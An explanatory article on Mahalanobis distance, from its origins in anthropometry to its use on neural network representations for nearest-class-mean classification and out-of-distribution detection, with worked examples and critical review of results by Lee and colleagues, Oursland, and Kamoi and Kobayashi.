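# Mahalanobis distance from class means as a measure of which category a neural network's representation resembles

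## What Mahalanobis distance measures and how it differs from Euclidean distance

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a group of points, in units of the group's spread. Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, gives a step of a given length the same weight in every direction. Mahalanobis distance gives that step less weight in directions where the group varies more.

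The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published the measure as a "generalised distance" in *On the generalized distance in Statistics* (1936). He wrote in *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta. Part II* (1931) that it grew out of his attempts in the 1920s to compare body measurements of Anglo-Indians with those of Indian castes and tribes. According to McLachlan's *Mahalanobis Distance* (1999), one of its first uses was in measuring skulls.

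Machine-learning researchers apply the same measure to the inside of neural networks. In a network that classifies photographs, the first layer turns the pixels into a list of numbers called activations. Each later layer turns the previous list into a new one, and the last layer outputs one score per category. The list at a given layer is the network's representation of the photograph at that layer. We can treat it as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per activation, often several hundred and sometimes several thousand. Most work on class distances uses the last hidden layer, the one just before the output scores.

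In a trained network, photographs of dogs tend to land in one region of this space and photographs of cats in another. The average of the dog representations is the class mean for dogs. To estimate which category the network treats a new photograph as resembling, one can compute the photograph's representation and measure its distance to each class mean.

In that procedure, finding the nearest class mean is different from determining whether the photograph is near any of them. A picture of a bus will be nearer to the dogs or nearer to the cats, since one of the two distances has to be smaller, but we learn very little from that if both are very large.

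### The formula

With a single measurement, Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between two values. McLachlan gives the example of two bell curves with means 0 and 1. The means are one standard deviation apart if both curves have variance 1, and two if both have variance 1/4, although the Euclidean distance between them is 1 in both cases. The narrower curves overlap less, so the best possible rule for assigning a new value to one of the two groups is wrong 15.9% of the time instead of 30.9%.

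Using several measurements at once brings two complications, and the data in Mahalanobis's (1940) *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta. Part III* illustrate both. The first is that measurements differ in spread. Among 200 people, height had a standard deviation of 67.65 mm and nasal length one of 4.37 mm. A 10 mm difference is therefore small for height (0.15 standard deviations) and large for nasal length (2.3), but Euclidean distance in millimetres treats the two as equal.

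Measurements can also be correlated. Among the 145 adults, nasal length and upper facial length had a correlation of 0.63, because the nose takes up a good part of the upper face. Someone one standard deviation above average on both lengths is 6.8 mm from the average by Euclidean distance. So is someone one standard deviation above average in nasal length and one below in upper facial length. But a long nose is ordinary on a long face and unusual on a short one, so the first person's Mahalanobis distance is about 1.1 and the second's is about 2.3.

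The formula that deals with both complications is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

x is the point, μ is the mean of the group, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product is a single number. D² is the squared distance. Most papers use it without taking the square root, which doesn't change which mean is nearest. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) applies this formula to image models, with x as the network's representation and one μ per class.

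The inverse matrix makes it hard to see what is going on, but there is a more readable version. Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions along which the group's variation is uncorrelated. These are its eigen-directions, v₁, v₂ and so on, and the variances along them are λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Write cᵢ for the coordinate of x − μ along vᵢ. Then

D²(x) = c₁²/λ₁ + c₂²/λ₂ + … (one term for each dimension)

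The covariance matrix Σ can be written as VΛVᵀ, where the columns of V are the eigenvectors of Σ and the diagonal of Λ holds the variance along each one. Inverting Σ then only requires inverting each variance. *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance* (Oursland, 2024) shows that the squared distance is a sum with one term per eigenvector, each term being the squared number of standard deviations between the point and the mean in that direction. Mahalanobis distance is therefore Euclidean distance measured in standard deviations along each eigenvector instead of in the original units.

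We can use this form to calculate the distances in the nose and face example. If we express both measurements in standard deviations, the eigen-direction along which both increase together has variance 1.63, and the one along which one increases as the other decreases has variance 0.37. Each of our two people lies entirely along one of these directions, with a squared coordinate of 2. Dividing 2 by 1.63 gives 1.2, and dividing 2 by 0.37 gives 5.4. The square roots are the distances given above, 1.1 and 2.3.

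A small deviation can also produce a large Mahalanobis distance if it lies along a direction in which the group has almost no variance. Networks with hundreds of activations can have many such directions.

### A case where the two distances disagree

Suppose a representation has only two activations. Class A has its mean at (0, 0) and class B at (4, 3). Both classes form long, flat elliptical clusters, with a standard deviation of 4 in the first coordinate, 0.5 in the second, and no correlation between the two. A new input has activations (4, 0.5).

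It is closer to B by Euclidean distance. The squared distance is 4² + 0.5² = 16.25 to A and 0² + 2.5² = 6.25 to B.

The point is much closer to A by Mahalanobis distance. It is one standard deviation from A's mean in each coordinate, so the squared distance is 16/16 + 0.25/0.25 = 2. It matches B's mean in the first coordinate but is five standard deviations below it in the second, so the squared distance is 0 + 6.25/0.25 = 25. Members of A often lie this far from A's mean, but a member of B would almost never lie as far below B's mean as this point does.

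### Whitening and changes of coordinates

We can also get the same numbers by rescaling the coordinates and then measuring Euclidean distance. Dividing the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 0.5 moves the means to (0, 0) and (1, 6) and the new input to (1, 1). Both clusters become round, with variance 1 in every direction. The squared Euclidean distances from the new input to the two means are then 2 and 25.

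A change of coordinates that makes a cluster round in this way is called whitening. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) gives a short proof that Mahalanobis distance equals Euclidean distance after whitening for any invertible covariance matrix. The matrix factors as Σ = CCᵀ, so its inverse is (C⁻¹)ᵀC⁻¹. Substituting this into the formula for squared Mahalanobis distance gives the squared Euclidean length of C⁻¹(x − μ), and C⁻¹ is a whitening matrix. There are infinitely many others, because a round cluster stays round when rotated. *Extending the Gini Index to Higher Dimensions via Whitening Processes* (2024) points out that they all give the same Euclidean length after whitening, though this isn't true of other measures of length, such as the sum of the coordinates' absolute values.

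The same data can be recorded in different coordinates. For example, we could divide the first coordinate by ten, as when switching from millimetres to centimetres, or replace the second coordinate with the sum of the two.

| Coordinates | Squared Euclidean distance to A | to B | Squared Mahalanobis distance to A | to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.25 | 6.25 | 2 | 25 |
| First coordinate divided by ten | 0.41 | 6.25 | 2 | 25 |
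| Second coordinate replaced by the sum | 36.25 | 6.25 | 2 | 25 |

The change of units alone reverses which class mean is nearest by Euclidean distance. The Mahalanobis distances stay the same because the covariance matrix changes along with the data. If any invertible matrix M transforms every point, differences from the mean become M(x − μ) and the covariance becomes MΣMᵀ, so the factors of M cancel in the formula. Of these transformations, only rotations and reflections preserve Euclidean distance.

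This matters for neural networks because the scale of an activation is partly arbitrary. Multiplying one activation in the last hidden layer by ten and dividing the weights that connect it to the output scores by ten leaves those scores unchanged. But it changes the Euclidean distances between representations, and may change which class mean is nearest. It seems wrong for a statement about what the network treats as similar to depend on a choice that doesn't affect its outputs.

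A drawback of whitening is that it treats every direction equally, including directions that have little effect on the network's output. If a network has stretched a direction because the distinction it encodes matters for the task, Mahalanobis distance removes that stretching along with arbitrary differences in scale.

### Which covariance matrix to use

So far both clusters had the same covariance matrix and we knew what it was. In practice we have to estimate it from example inputs, and there are three common choices.

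A shared covariance is a single matrix for all classes. To estimate it, one subtracts the class mean from each example and computes the covariance of the differences across all classes. With two classes of n₁ and n₂ examples and covariance matrices S₁ and S₂, the usual pooled estimate is ((n₁ − 1)S₁ + (n₂ − 1)S₂) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2). Subtracting the mean of all the data instead would count the gap between the classes as ordinary variation. In the example above, with equally many inputs from A and B, that mistake would shrink the squared distances from 2 and 25 to about 0.8 and 3.0.

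A per-class covariance gives each class its own matrix, which is the natural choice if, for example, dogs vary in ways that cats do not. But it requires far more data. A layer with 768 activations, a common size in language and vision models, has a covariance matrix with 295,296 distinct entries, and ten classes need ten such matrices. With too few examples, the estimates are very inaccurate. Per-class covariance also favors classes with a large spread, because nearly everything is a small distance from them.

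A diagonal covariance keeps the variance of each activation and sets all the correlations to zero. We then divide each squared difference by that activation's variance and add up the results. This takes only 768 numbers for the same layer and solves the problem of units. But it ignores correlation, so the person with the long nose on the short face would come out exactly as ordinary as the one with the long nose on the long face. The distance also changes when coordinates are mixed, as in the last row of the table.

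Euclidean distance is the special case of Mahalanobis distance in which the covariance matrix is the identity, so every dimension has variance 1 and no two dimensions are correlated. Using it on a network's representations in effect assumes that the clusters are round and equal in size.

A full matrix of either kind has no inverse if the examples do not vary at all in some direction, because the formula then divides by zero. This always happens with a class's own full matrix when the class has fewer examples than the layer has activations. *Mahalanonbis Distance Informed by Clustering* (2017) uses the standard remedy, the pseudo-inverse, which keeps the directions in which the examples vary and drops the others. A new input can then deviate along a dropped direction without changing its distance.

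### Comparing the distances to two means

Under a shared covariance, the comparison between two classes has a much simpler structure than the distances themselves. Expand the squared distance from x to A's mean and to B's mean. Both contain the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which is the only place where x appears squared, and it disappears when one subtracts. What remains is

D²_A(x) − D²_B(x) = 2wᵀ(x − m), with w = Σ⁻¹(μ_B − μ_A)

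where m is the midpoint between the two means. So the input affects the comparison only through its projection on a single direction, w, the inverse covariance times the difference of the means. A positive result puts x nearer to B and a negative one puts it nearer to A. The boundary, where the result is zero, is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more.

In the example, w is (4/16, 3/0.25) = (0.25, 12) and the midpoint is (2, 1.5). The input at (4, 0.5) differs from the midpoint by (2, −1), so the formula gives 2 × (0.5 − 12) = −23, which matches 2 − 25. Almost all the weight is on the second coordinate, where the clusters are narrow, so the boundary is nearly horizontal.

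If the input moves a long way at right angles to w, to (52, −0.5), its squared distances become 170 to A and 193 to B. The difference is still −23, so A is still the nearer class. But the point is now at least 13 standard deviations from both means and resembles neither class. Moving the input this way changes whether it is near any class without changing which class is nearest.

The same holds with more classes. K class means differ along at most K − 1 independent directions, so in a ten-class network with 768 activations, at most nine directions determine which mean is nearest, although all 768 dimensions contribute to the distance from it.

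Statisticians call the straight-boundary rule linear discriminant analysis. R. A. Fisher introduced it in 1936 while looking for the weighted sum of measurements that varies most between groups relative to its variation within them. Chaudhuri (2020), in *C R Rao and Mahalanobis' distance*, explains that for two groups with a common covariance matrix, Fisher's rule assigns an observation to the group whose mean is closer in Mahalanobis distance. C. R. Rao showed in 1948 that when Gaussian (bell-shaped) groups are equally common and differ only in their means, no other rule makes fewer errors on average. If the groups' covariance matrices differ, the squared terms no longer cancel and the best boundary is curved and quadratic.

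One of Rao's examples was a skeleton from an Iron Age camp on Highdown Hill in Sussex. The problem was to decide whether the skull more likely belonged to a Bronze Age population or an Iron Age one. That is a sensible question if the archaeologists are right that it came from one of the two. But the rule assigns every skull, whatever its period, to one of these populations, so it can't show that a skull came from neither.

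### How large a distance is large

To tell whether an input is near any class, we need to know how far real members of a class usually are from its mean. If the class is a Gaussian cluster, then after whitening, each of the d coordinates is an independent standard normal variable, whose square has mean 1 and variance 2. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of these d squares, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and variance 2d.

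In the two-dimensional example, members of A have an average squared distance of 2 from A's mean, the same as the new input. About four in a million members of B would have a squared distance of 25 or more from B's mean.

In a layer with 768 activations, squared distances average 768, with a standard deviation of about 39, so most members of the class fall between 690 and 846. The same squared distance of 25 would be closer to the mean than any real example is likely to come. One of 900 would be suspicious because it is more than three standard deviations above average, even though the distance itself (30, against a typical 27.7) is only 8% longer than usual. A raw value can't be interpreted without the number of dimensions, so *Nonlinearity and Uncertainty Informed Moment-Matching Gaussian Mixture Splitting* (2024) recommends comparing the squared distance with the dimension.

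The average of d holds for a cluster of any shape, as long as the mean and covariance matrix are correct, but the variance of 2d depends on the Gaussian assumption, which real representations satisfy only roughly. In practice, it is safer to compare a distance with those of ordinary examples that were not used to estimate the mean and covariance.

### Measuring how well the distance detects unfamiliar inputs

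An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that belongs to none of the categories the clusters represent. A "near" OOD input resembles those categories, such as a picture of a wolf given to a network trained only on dogs and cats. A page of text would be a "far" OOD input for that network because it resembles neither category. Janiak and colleagues use the usual Mahalanobis detector, which computes the squared distance from an input to the nearest class mean and treats inputs with larger distances as more likely to be OOD.

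To test a detector, researchers run it on ordinary inputs and OOD inputs and see how well the scores separate the two. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen OOD input as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, so lower is better. If the threshold accepts 950 of 1,000 ordinary photographs and 300 of 1,000 OOD ones, FPR@95 is 30%. Guessing gives 95%. A detector that ranks most pairs correctly can still have a high FPR@95 if it gives a minority of ordinary inputs very large distances, because the threshold then has to be loose enough to admit them.

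Both depend only on the order of the scores, so researchers can compare networks whose layers have different numbers of activations. Neither measures accuracy, the share of inputs whose nearest class mean is that of their true class.

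## Image classifiers: the nearest class mean compared with the network's own prediction

An image classifier predicts the category with the highest output score. Choosing the category with the nearest class mean, by Mahalanobis distance, gives a second prediction from the same representation. Mensink and colleagues proposed this rule for hand-crafted image features, according to *FeCAM* (2023). *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) later brought it to deep networks, applying it to the features of networks that were already trained.

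### From Gaussian classes to softmax

Most classifiers turn their output scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The score for class c is a weighted sum of the activations x in the last hidden layer, plus a constant:

P(c | x) = exp(w_cᵀx + b_c) / Σₖ exp(w_kᵀx + b_k)

Lee and colleagues reach the same formula from a different starting point. Suppose the representations of each class form a Gaussian cluster with its own mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. The density of class c at x is then proportional to exp(−½D²_c(x)), where D²_c(x) is the squared Mahalanobis distance from x to μ_c. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given x is this density times the class's frequency β_c, divided by the sum of the same product over all classes.

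Expanding the squared distance gives

−½D²_c(x) = −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term on the right is the same for every class, so it cancels in the division. This leaves a softmax with weights w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and constants b_c = −½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c. If the classes are equally common, the class with the highest probability is the one with the nearest mean.

The cancelled term matters for judging whether the input is near any class. In the earlier two-cluster example, the squared distances to A and B differ by 23 both for the input (4, 0.5) and for the remote input (52, −0.5), so the formula gives A the same probability for both, 1/(1 + e^(−11.5)), or 99.999%. Softmax can therefore assign a very high probability to one class even when the input resembles neither. The distances themselves still show how far the input is from each class.

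### Why softmax features need not be Gaussian

Lee and colleagues concluded from this equivalence that the features of a softmax classifier "might" also be Gaussian. They were right to be cautious, because many class distributions give a softmax, not just Gaussians with a shared covariance.

*Estimation of Non-Normalized Mixture Models and Clustering Using Deep Representation* (Matsuda and Hyvärinen, 2018) shows that softmax fixes only the ratio between the densities of any two classes, which must be an exponential function of a weighted sum of the features. One class can have a density of any shape, as long as every other class's density is the first class's density multiplied by such a function. The unknown shape then cancels out of the probabilities, as the squared term did above.

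For example, suppose there is only one activation, x, which is never negative. Class A has density e^(−x), class B has density 2e^(−2x), and the two are equally common. Both densities are highest at zero and fall as x increases, so neither resembles a bell curve. But the logarithm of their ratio is x − log 2, which is linear in x, so a softmax with suitable weights gives exactly the right probabilities. Its boundary is where the densities cross, at about 0.69. The nearest-mean rule puts the boundary at 0.75, halfway between the class means of 1 and 0.5. Softmax assigns inputs between these boundaries to A, while the nearest-mean rule assigns them to B. About 3% of each class falls in that range.

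Real features often fail the Gaussian assumption too. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) subtracted the class means from the features of SwinV2-B, a large image model, and found that the results had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, although another model's features fitted the assumption fairly well. In *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, Chapman and Farvardin (2024) found long-tailed activations in three convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition. But they appear to have pooled all the classes, and a mixture of ten Gaussian clusters wouldn't look Gaussian either, so their result is weaker evidence against Lee and colleagues' assumption.

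The derivation is therefore a reason to try the nearest-mean rule on a softmax network, but only experiments can show whether the rule works.

### The procedure and its accuracy

The method leaves the network's weights unchanged. For a basic version at the last hidden layer, the steps are:

1. Run every training image through the network and record the vector of activations in the last hidden layer.
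2. Average the vectors of each class to get its class mean.
3. Compute the shared covariance matrix.
4. For a new image, record the same layer's activations and compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean.
5. Take the class with the smallest distance as the label, and keep the distance itself as a measure of how unusual the image is.

Lee and colleagues tested nearest-mean labels with a 34-layer ResNet, a standard convolutional network, on three datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny colour photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and SVHN contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. The network's own softmax predictions were right for 93.67% of test images on CIFAR-10, 78.34% on CIFAR-100 and 96.68% on SVHN. The nearest-mean labels were as accurate on all three. This surprised the researchers because classifiers that model the density of each class usually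 do much worse than softmax classifiers when trained from scratch.

The two methods can be equally accurate and still label many images differently. If each is wrong on 633 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, their labels could differ on as many as 1,266 images, which would happen if they had no errors in common. Lee and colleagues compared only overall accuracy. Their result shows that the class means capture about as much category information as the output layer does, but it doesn't show that the nearest mean matches the network's prediction for a particular image.

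Euclidean distance can also work well on classes that the network learned in training, as *FeCAM* found on CIFAR-100. Training tends to pull each class into a compact cluster, an effect known as neural collapse, and the rounder the clusters are, the less the covariance matrix has to correct. *Neural Networks Classify Through the Class-Wise Means of Their Representations* (Seddik and Tamaazousti, 2022) gives a related reason by showing that, for certain activation functions, the softmax weights of each class tend towards its class mean. The Gaussian derivation gives weights of Σ⁻¹μ_c instead, but when the shared cluster shape is round, these are the class mean times a constant, and both distances pick the same nearest mean.

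### Detecting images from no known class

Lee and colleagues then used the smallest distance to detect OOD images. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with TinyImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, as the OOD set, Mahalanobis distance did better than both Euclidean distance and the highest softmax probability. They gave more detailed results for the same kind of network with SVHN as the OOD set. SVHN contains images of house numbers, which fit none of CIFAR-10's categories because those are all animals and vehicles.

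| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 89.88% | 67.53% |
| ODIN | 96.65% | 13.45% |
| Distance to the nearest class mean | 93.92% | 45.49% |
| Distance with input adjustment | 98.30% | 7.74% |
| Distance from several layers | 98.37% | 8.55% |
| Distance with both additions | 99.14% | 3.58% |

The distance alone works better than the softmax probability but is still unreliable. A threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepts nearly half of the house-number images. ODIN, an earlier method that adjusts both the image and the softmax function, does better. Most of the final performance comes from the two additions.

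The input adjustment calculates how each pixel affects the distance to the nearest class mean, shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that reduces this distance, and measures the distance again. This makes ordinary and OOD images easier to tell apart. The other addition measures the distance at several layers of the network, using separate class means and a separate covariance matrix for each layer, and takes a weighted sum of the results.

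For the table above, Lee and colleagues chose the size of the pixel shift and the weights of the layers using validation images from SVHN itself, so the detector had been tuned on the kind of unfamiliar image it was meant to detect. When they tuned instead on adversarial images, which are ordinary images altered slightly to make the network err, AUROC fell from 99.1% to 95.5%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, it fell from 98.4% to 84.4%. Both results still beat the softmax probability. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) later found that the best size of pixel shift varied from 0 to 0.05 depending on the pair of datasets.

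The bare distance has done worse in later comparisons on harder data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) tested many detectors under common conditions and reported these AUROC figures, with distance to the nearest individual training examples as a comparison:

| Training data | Nearest class mean, near OOD | far OOD | Nearest training examples, near OOD | far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.20% | 89.72% | 90.64% | 92.96% |
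| ImageNet-1K (1,000 categories) | 55.44% | 74.25% | 71.10% | 90.18% |

On ImageNet-1K, the distance to the nearest class mean is only slightly better than guessing when the OOD images resemble the known categories.

Using several layers can still greatly improve the detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) images. On one of the medical image sets in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), the average AUROC for near OOD images was 63.21% with the last layer alone and 91.84% with several layers. But I don't think this means that using several layers measures resemblance to categories better. Early layers of an image network mostly respond to features such as colour and texture, so a large distance there probably means that the image is unusual in those features. That is useful for detecting unusual images, but it is little help in judging which category an image resembles.

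### Adding classes the network was never trained on

A softmax layer has no output for a category that was missing from training, but the nearest-mean rule can add one using only some example images. Lee and colleagues compute the mean and covariance matrix of the images' representations, then update the shared covariance matrix. If there were C classes before, the new shared matrix is C/(C + 1) times the old one plus 1/(C + 1) times the new class's matrix. Every class therefore has the same weight, however many examples it has.

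They tested this by adding classes one at a time to a network with 512 activations in its last hidden layer. The other methods were a nearest-mean rule with Euclidean distance and a softmax layer retrained on the new classes and a small store of old examples. For each method, they added a bonus to the new classes' scores and varied its size, since a larger bonus raises accuracy on new classes but lowers it on old ones. They then measured the area under the curve of old-class accuracy against new-class accuracy, which would be 100% for a method that was perfect on both.

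| Original classes | New classes | Mahalanobis | Euclidean | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of CIFAR-100 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 40.0% | 32.9% | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes | 22.1% | 17.1% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 47.7% | 43.0% | 41.0% |

Mahalanobis distance performed best in all three settings. The comparison with softmax is limited because Lee and colleagues retrained only the last layer. Retraining the whole network on all the data might well have done better, but it would have taken much more computation.

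Mahalanobis distance's lead over Euclidean distance is easier to interpret, since both rules use the same representations and class means. *FeCAM* reports a sharper form of the same pattern. Euclidean distance classified the original classes very well, but Mahalanobis distance was far better on new ones. The new classes formed wider clusters whose spread varied more across directions, because training had compacted the original classes but had not included the new ones. Correcting for spread therefore matters more for the new classes.

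These results also show that a network's representation can separate categories for which it has no output at all.

### Reading individual images with class maps

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2022), in *Silhouettes and quasi residual plots for neural nets and tree-based classifiers*, examine individual images, whereas accuracy and AUROC summarise thousands. For each category, they draw a "class map", a two-dimensional plot with one point for each image that has that label.

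The vertical coordinate is the probability of the alternative class, or PAC. It compares the probability that the network gives to the image's label with the highest probability it gives to any other class:

PAC = p(best alternative) / (p(label) + p(best alternative))

If the network assigns a photograph labelled "aeroplane" a probability of 30% for aeroplane, 60% for ship and 10% for everything else, the photograph's PAC is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 0.67. Any value above 0.5 means that the network gives another class a higher probability than the labelled one.

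The horizontal coordinate is farness, the probability that a random member of the class lies closer to the class than this image does. An image with a farness of 0.99 is further out than 99% of the class. Farness is easier to interpret than a raw distance because one doesn't need to know the number of dimensions or assume that the cluster is Gaussian. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw call an image an outlier if its farness exceeds 0.99 for every class, as does *Robust discriminant analysis* (2024). This criterion is used to judge whether the image fits any class, whereas PAC is used to judge which class fits best.

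They measure distance using the ten output scores before softmax, with a separate covariance for each class, whereas Lee and colleagues use the last hidden layer. Each covariance matrix has only 55 distinct entries, and each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so the estimates should be good. But this distance misses any deviation that doesn't change the output scores. In the two-cluster example, with the weights derived above, the inputs (4, 0.5) and (52, −0.5) have identical output scores, so they would have identical farness.

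The network in their example is a 56-layer ResNet with 94% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images. Most of the aeroplanes have a low PAC, but the class map shows a group that the network classifies as ships. Five of the images that Raymaekers and Rousseeuw picked out from this group have water in them. Three show seaplanes, and one shows an aeroplane and a ship together. The network probably associates water with ships, though the evidence comes from looking at the pictures. A stronger test would be to edit out the water and see whether the prediction changes.

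At least two of the seaplanes are also outliers. The network labels them "ship", but their output scores are unlike those of ordinary ships or aeroplanes. Two other aeroplanes, one photographed from an odd angle above a city and one that may be a stealth plane, get the right label but lie far from every class. A correct prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that the image is typical of its class.

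Among the images labelled "cat", the one with the highest PAC is a picture of a frog. It also has a very high farness from the cat class. The dataset label was wrong, and the network was correct not to predict "cat". The frog would have been hard to find in a plain list of misclassified images, but its extreme position on the map made it stand out. The network also misclassifies some real cats. Several look like dogs or have backgrounds common in photographs of dogs. A cat in a blue container is classified as a ship, and it is also an outlier.

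In both maps, images with a high PAC tend to have a high farness. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw take this to mean that unusual images cause more of the errors on CIFAR-10 than random labeling mistakes do. A single high farness value still calls for caution, because by definition about 1% of a class has a farness above 0.99 from its own class, so some good images of cats will always score that high.

### Whether layers compute such distances themselves

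In all the work above, researchers calculate the distances after the network has produced its activations. Oursland proposed in 2024 that a network's layers already compute Mahalanobis distances, one direction at a time.

The number of standard deviations between x and the mean μ along an eigen-direction v with variance λ is |vᵀ(x − μ)|/√λ. This equals |wᵀx + b| if w = v/√λ and b = −vᵀμ/√λ, so a unit that takes a weighted sum, adds a constant and takes the absolute value can compute the distance in one direction exactly. In the two-cluster example, B has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the second coordinate. The unit |2x₂ − 6| gives 5 for an input with x₂ = 0.5, the same five standard deviations as before. Most networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and leave positive ones unchanged. Two ReLU units with opposite weights and constants add up to the same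 absolute value.

On this view, a small activation means the input is close to something the unit has learned, whereas the usual view is that a large activation means a feature is present.

The algebra fits every such unit, whatever it has learned. Given any nonzero weights w, one can call 1/‖w‖ the standard deviation and call any point where the sum is zero the mean. The unit measures distance from a real class only if that point is the class's mean and 1/‖w‖ matches the class's spread, and the algebra doesn't show that training brings this about. A full Mahalanobis distance also requires summing the squares of many such terms. Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, accepts that the computation is the same on either view and that only its interpretation differs.

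Oursland (2024), in *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, tested this on networks with one hidden layer that classified MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. After training, Oursland altered the sums in the hidden units and measured accuracy on the training images, averaged over 20 runs.

| Change to the hidden units | Accuracy with ReLU | Accuracy with absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.33% | 99.99% |
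| Scale to 10% | 98.10% | 99.98% |
| Scale to 1,000% | 98.33% | 99.99% |
| Cap at half the maximum | 98.14% | 99.60% |
| Shift up by 10% of the range | 96.31% | 81.40% |
| Shift up by 25% of the range | 81.60% | 23.43% |

Oursland argues that scaling and capping disturb large activations, while shifting moves the zero point from which a unit would measure distance. Only shifting did much damage, so the networks must rely on distance.

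I don't think that follows. Multiplying every hidden activation by the same positive number also multiplies every output score by that number, apart from the constants in the last layer, so the order of the scores hardly changes and the prediction would stay the same on either view. Shifting changes the relative sizes of the activations, which would also hurt a network that relied on large activations. Capping is a better test, but a cap at half the maximum may leave most activations unchanged, and a cap at 10% of the maximum cut accuracy to 87.56% with ReLU and 71.05% with absolute value. Oursland admits that the experiments can't rule out the usual view, partly because nobody has defined it precisely enough to test.

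The follow-up, *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (Oursland, 2025), gave mixed results. Oursland forced the outputs of small MNIST networks to be either non-negative, so that the correct digit had to have the largest activation, or non-positive, so that it had to have the smallest activation before a change of sign. If networks tend to learn distances, the second design should be more accurate. With ReLU it was, reaching about 95% or more, while the first design was right only about half the time. But many of the first design's output units had become stuck at zero, a known problem with ReLU and a simpler explanation for the gap. With absolute values instead of ReLU, the first design did better, scoring 95% to 96% against 90% to 92% for the second.

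Oursland then built a layer that explicitly measures the distance to one learned reference point per digit. Networks with this layer reached 97.3% to 97.6% accuracy, slightly more than the ordinary ones, which suggests distance layers can be a good design. But they did equally well when the correct digit's reference point had to be the furthest from the input instead of the nearest. A network can evidently use distances without placing its reference points at the class means.

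These experiments mostly measured accuracy on one easy dataset. A more direct test would check whether the weighted sum in each unit of an ordinary trained network is zero near the mean of some class, and compare the length of the unit's weight vector with the spread of that class.

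## Which directions in the representation produce the distance

The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum with one term per eigenvector of the covariance matrix, so we can measure how much each direction contributes when an input lies far from every class. In at least one well-studied network, most of the signal came from directions other than those that separate the classes from each other.

### Directions that classify and directions that detect

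In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) questioned the assumption in Lee and colleagues' detector that all classes share one covariance matrix. The assumption is implausible for a softmax network because a class's output score keeps growing as a representation moves further out in that class's direction, so each class tends to stretch outward from the origin along its own direction. When Kamoi and Kobayashi plotted a digit classifier with only two activations in its last hidden layer, the shared covariance clearly didn't fit. Yet the detector works well on networks with hundreds of activations. They suspected that it relies on directions that matter little for classification.

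Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this on the 512 activations in the last hidden layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They used principal component analysis, which finds the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix and orders them from largest variance to smallest. A simple linear classifier was right for 94.1% of images using all 512 components, and its accuracy was the same using only the first 9. Using components 10 to 512, it was right for 20.5%, where guessing gives 10%. Nine is a natural place to cut because ten class means can differ along at most nine directions, though Kamoi and Kobayashi describe the choice as arbitrary.

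They then measured how well each group of directions detects the house numbers of SVHN. A "partial" Mahalanobis distance adds up the terms for only some of the directions. A "marginal" distance ignores the class labels and uses the mean and covariance of all the training data.

| Distance | Components | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| To the nearest class mean | All 512 | 93.92% |
| To the nearest class mean | 1 to 9 | 88.09% |
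| To the nearest class mean | 10 to 512 | 94.05% |
| To the mean of all the data | All 512 | 93.92% |
| To the mean of all the data | 10 to 512 | 93.94% |
| Euclidean | – | 89.33% |

The 503 low-variance components alone perform as well as the full distance, and leaving out the class labels doesn't reduce performance. The first 9 components also carry some signal, but adding them to the other 503 doesn't help.

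The comparison with classification accuracy is inexact because "components 10 to 512" means slightly different directions in the two experiments. Kamoi and Kobayashi subtracted the nearest class mean from each image before computing the components for the distances to class means, but not for the classifier. The contrast is just as strong for the last marginal distance in the table, which uses the same components as the classifier. Those directions classify only 20.5% of images correctly but detect house numbers with an AUROC of 93.94%.

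If the distance uses information that the output scores mostly ignore, combining it with a detector based on those scores should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN, a detector of this kind, to the multi-layer version of the distance, tuned the result on SVHN and tested it on TinyImageNet. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, ODIN alone reached 82.9%, the distance to class means 87.8% and the two together 98.3%. Adding ODIN did not help in every case, since for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 the marginal distance reached 85.1% alone but only 70.0% with ODIN. The distance to class means reached 58.4% for that network.

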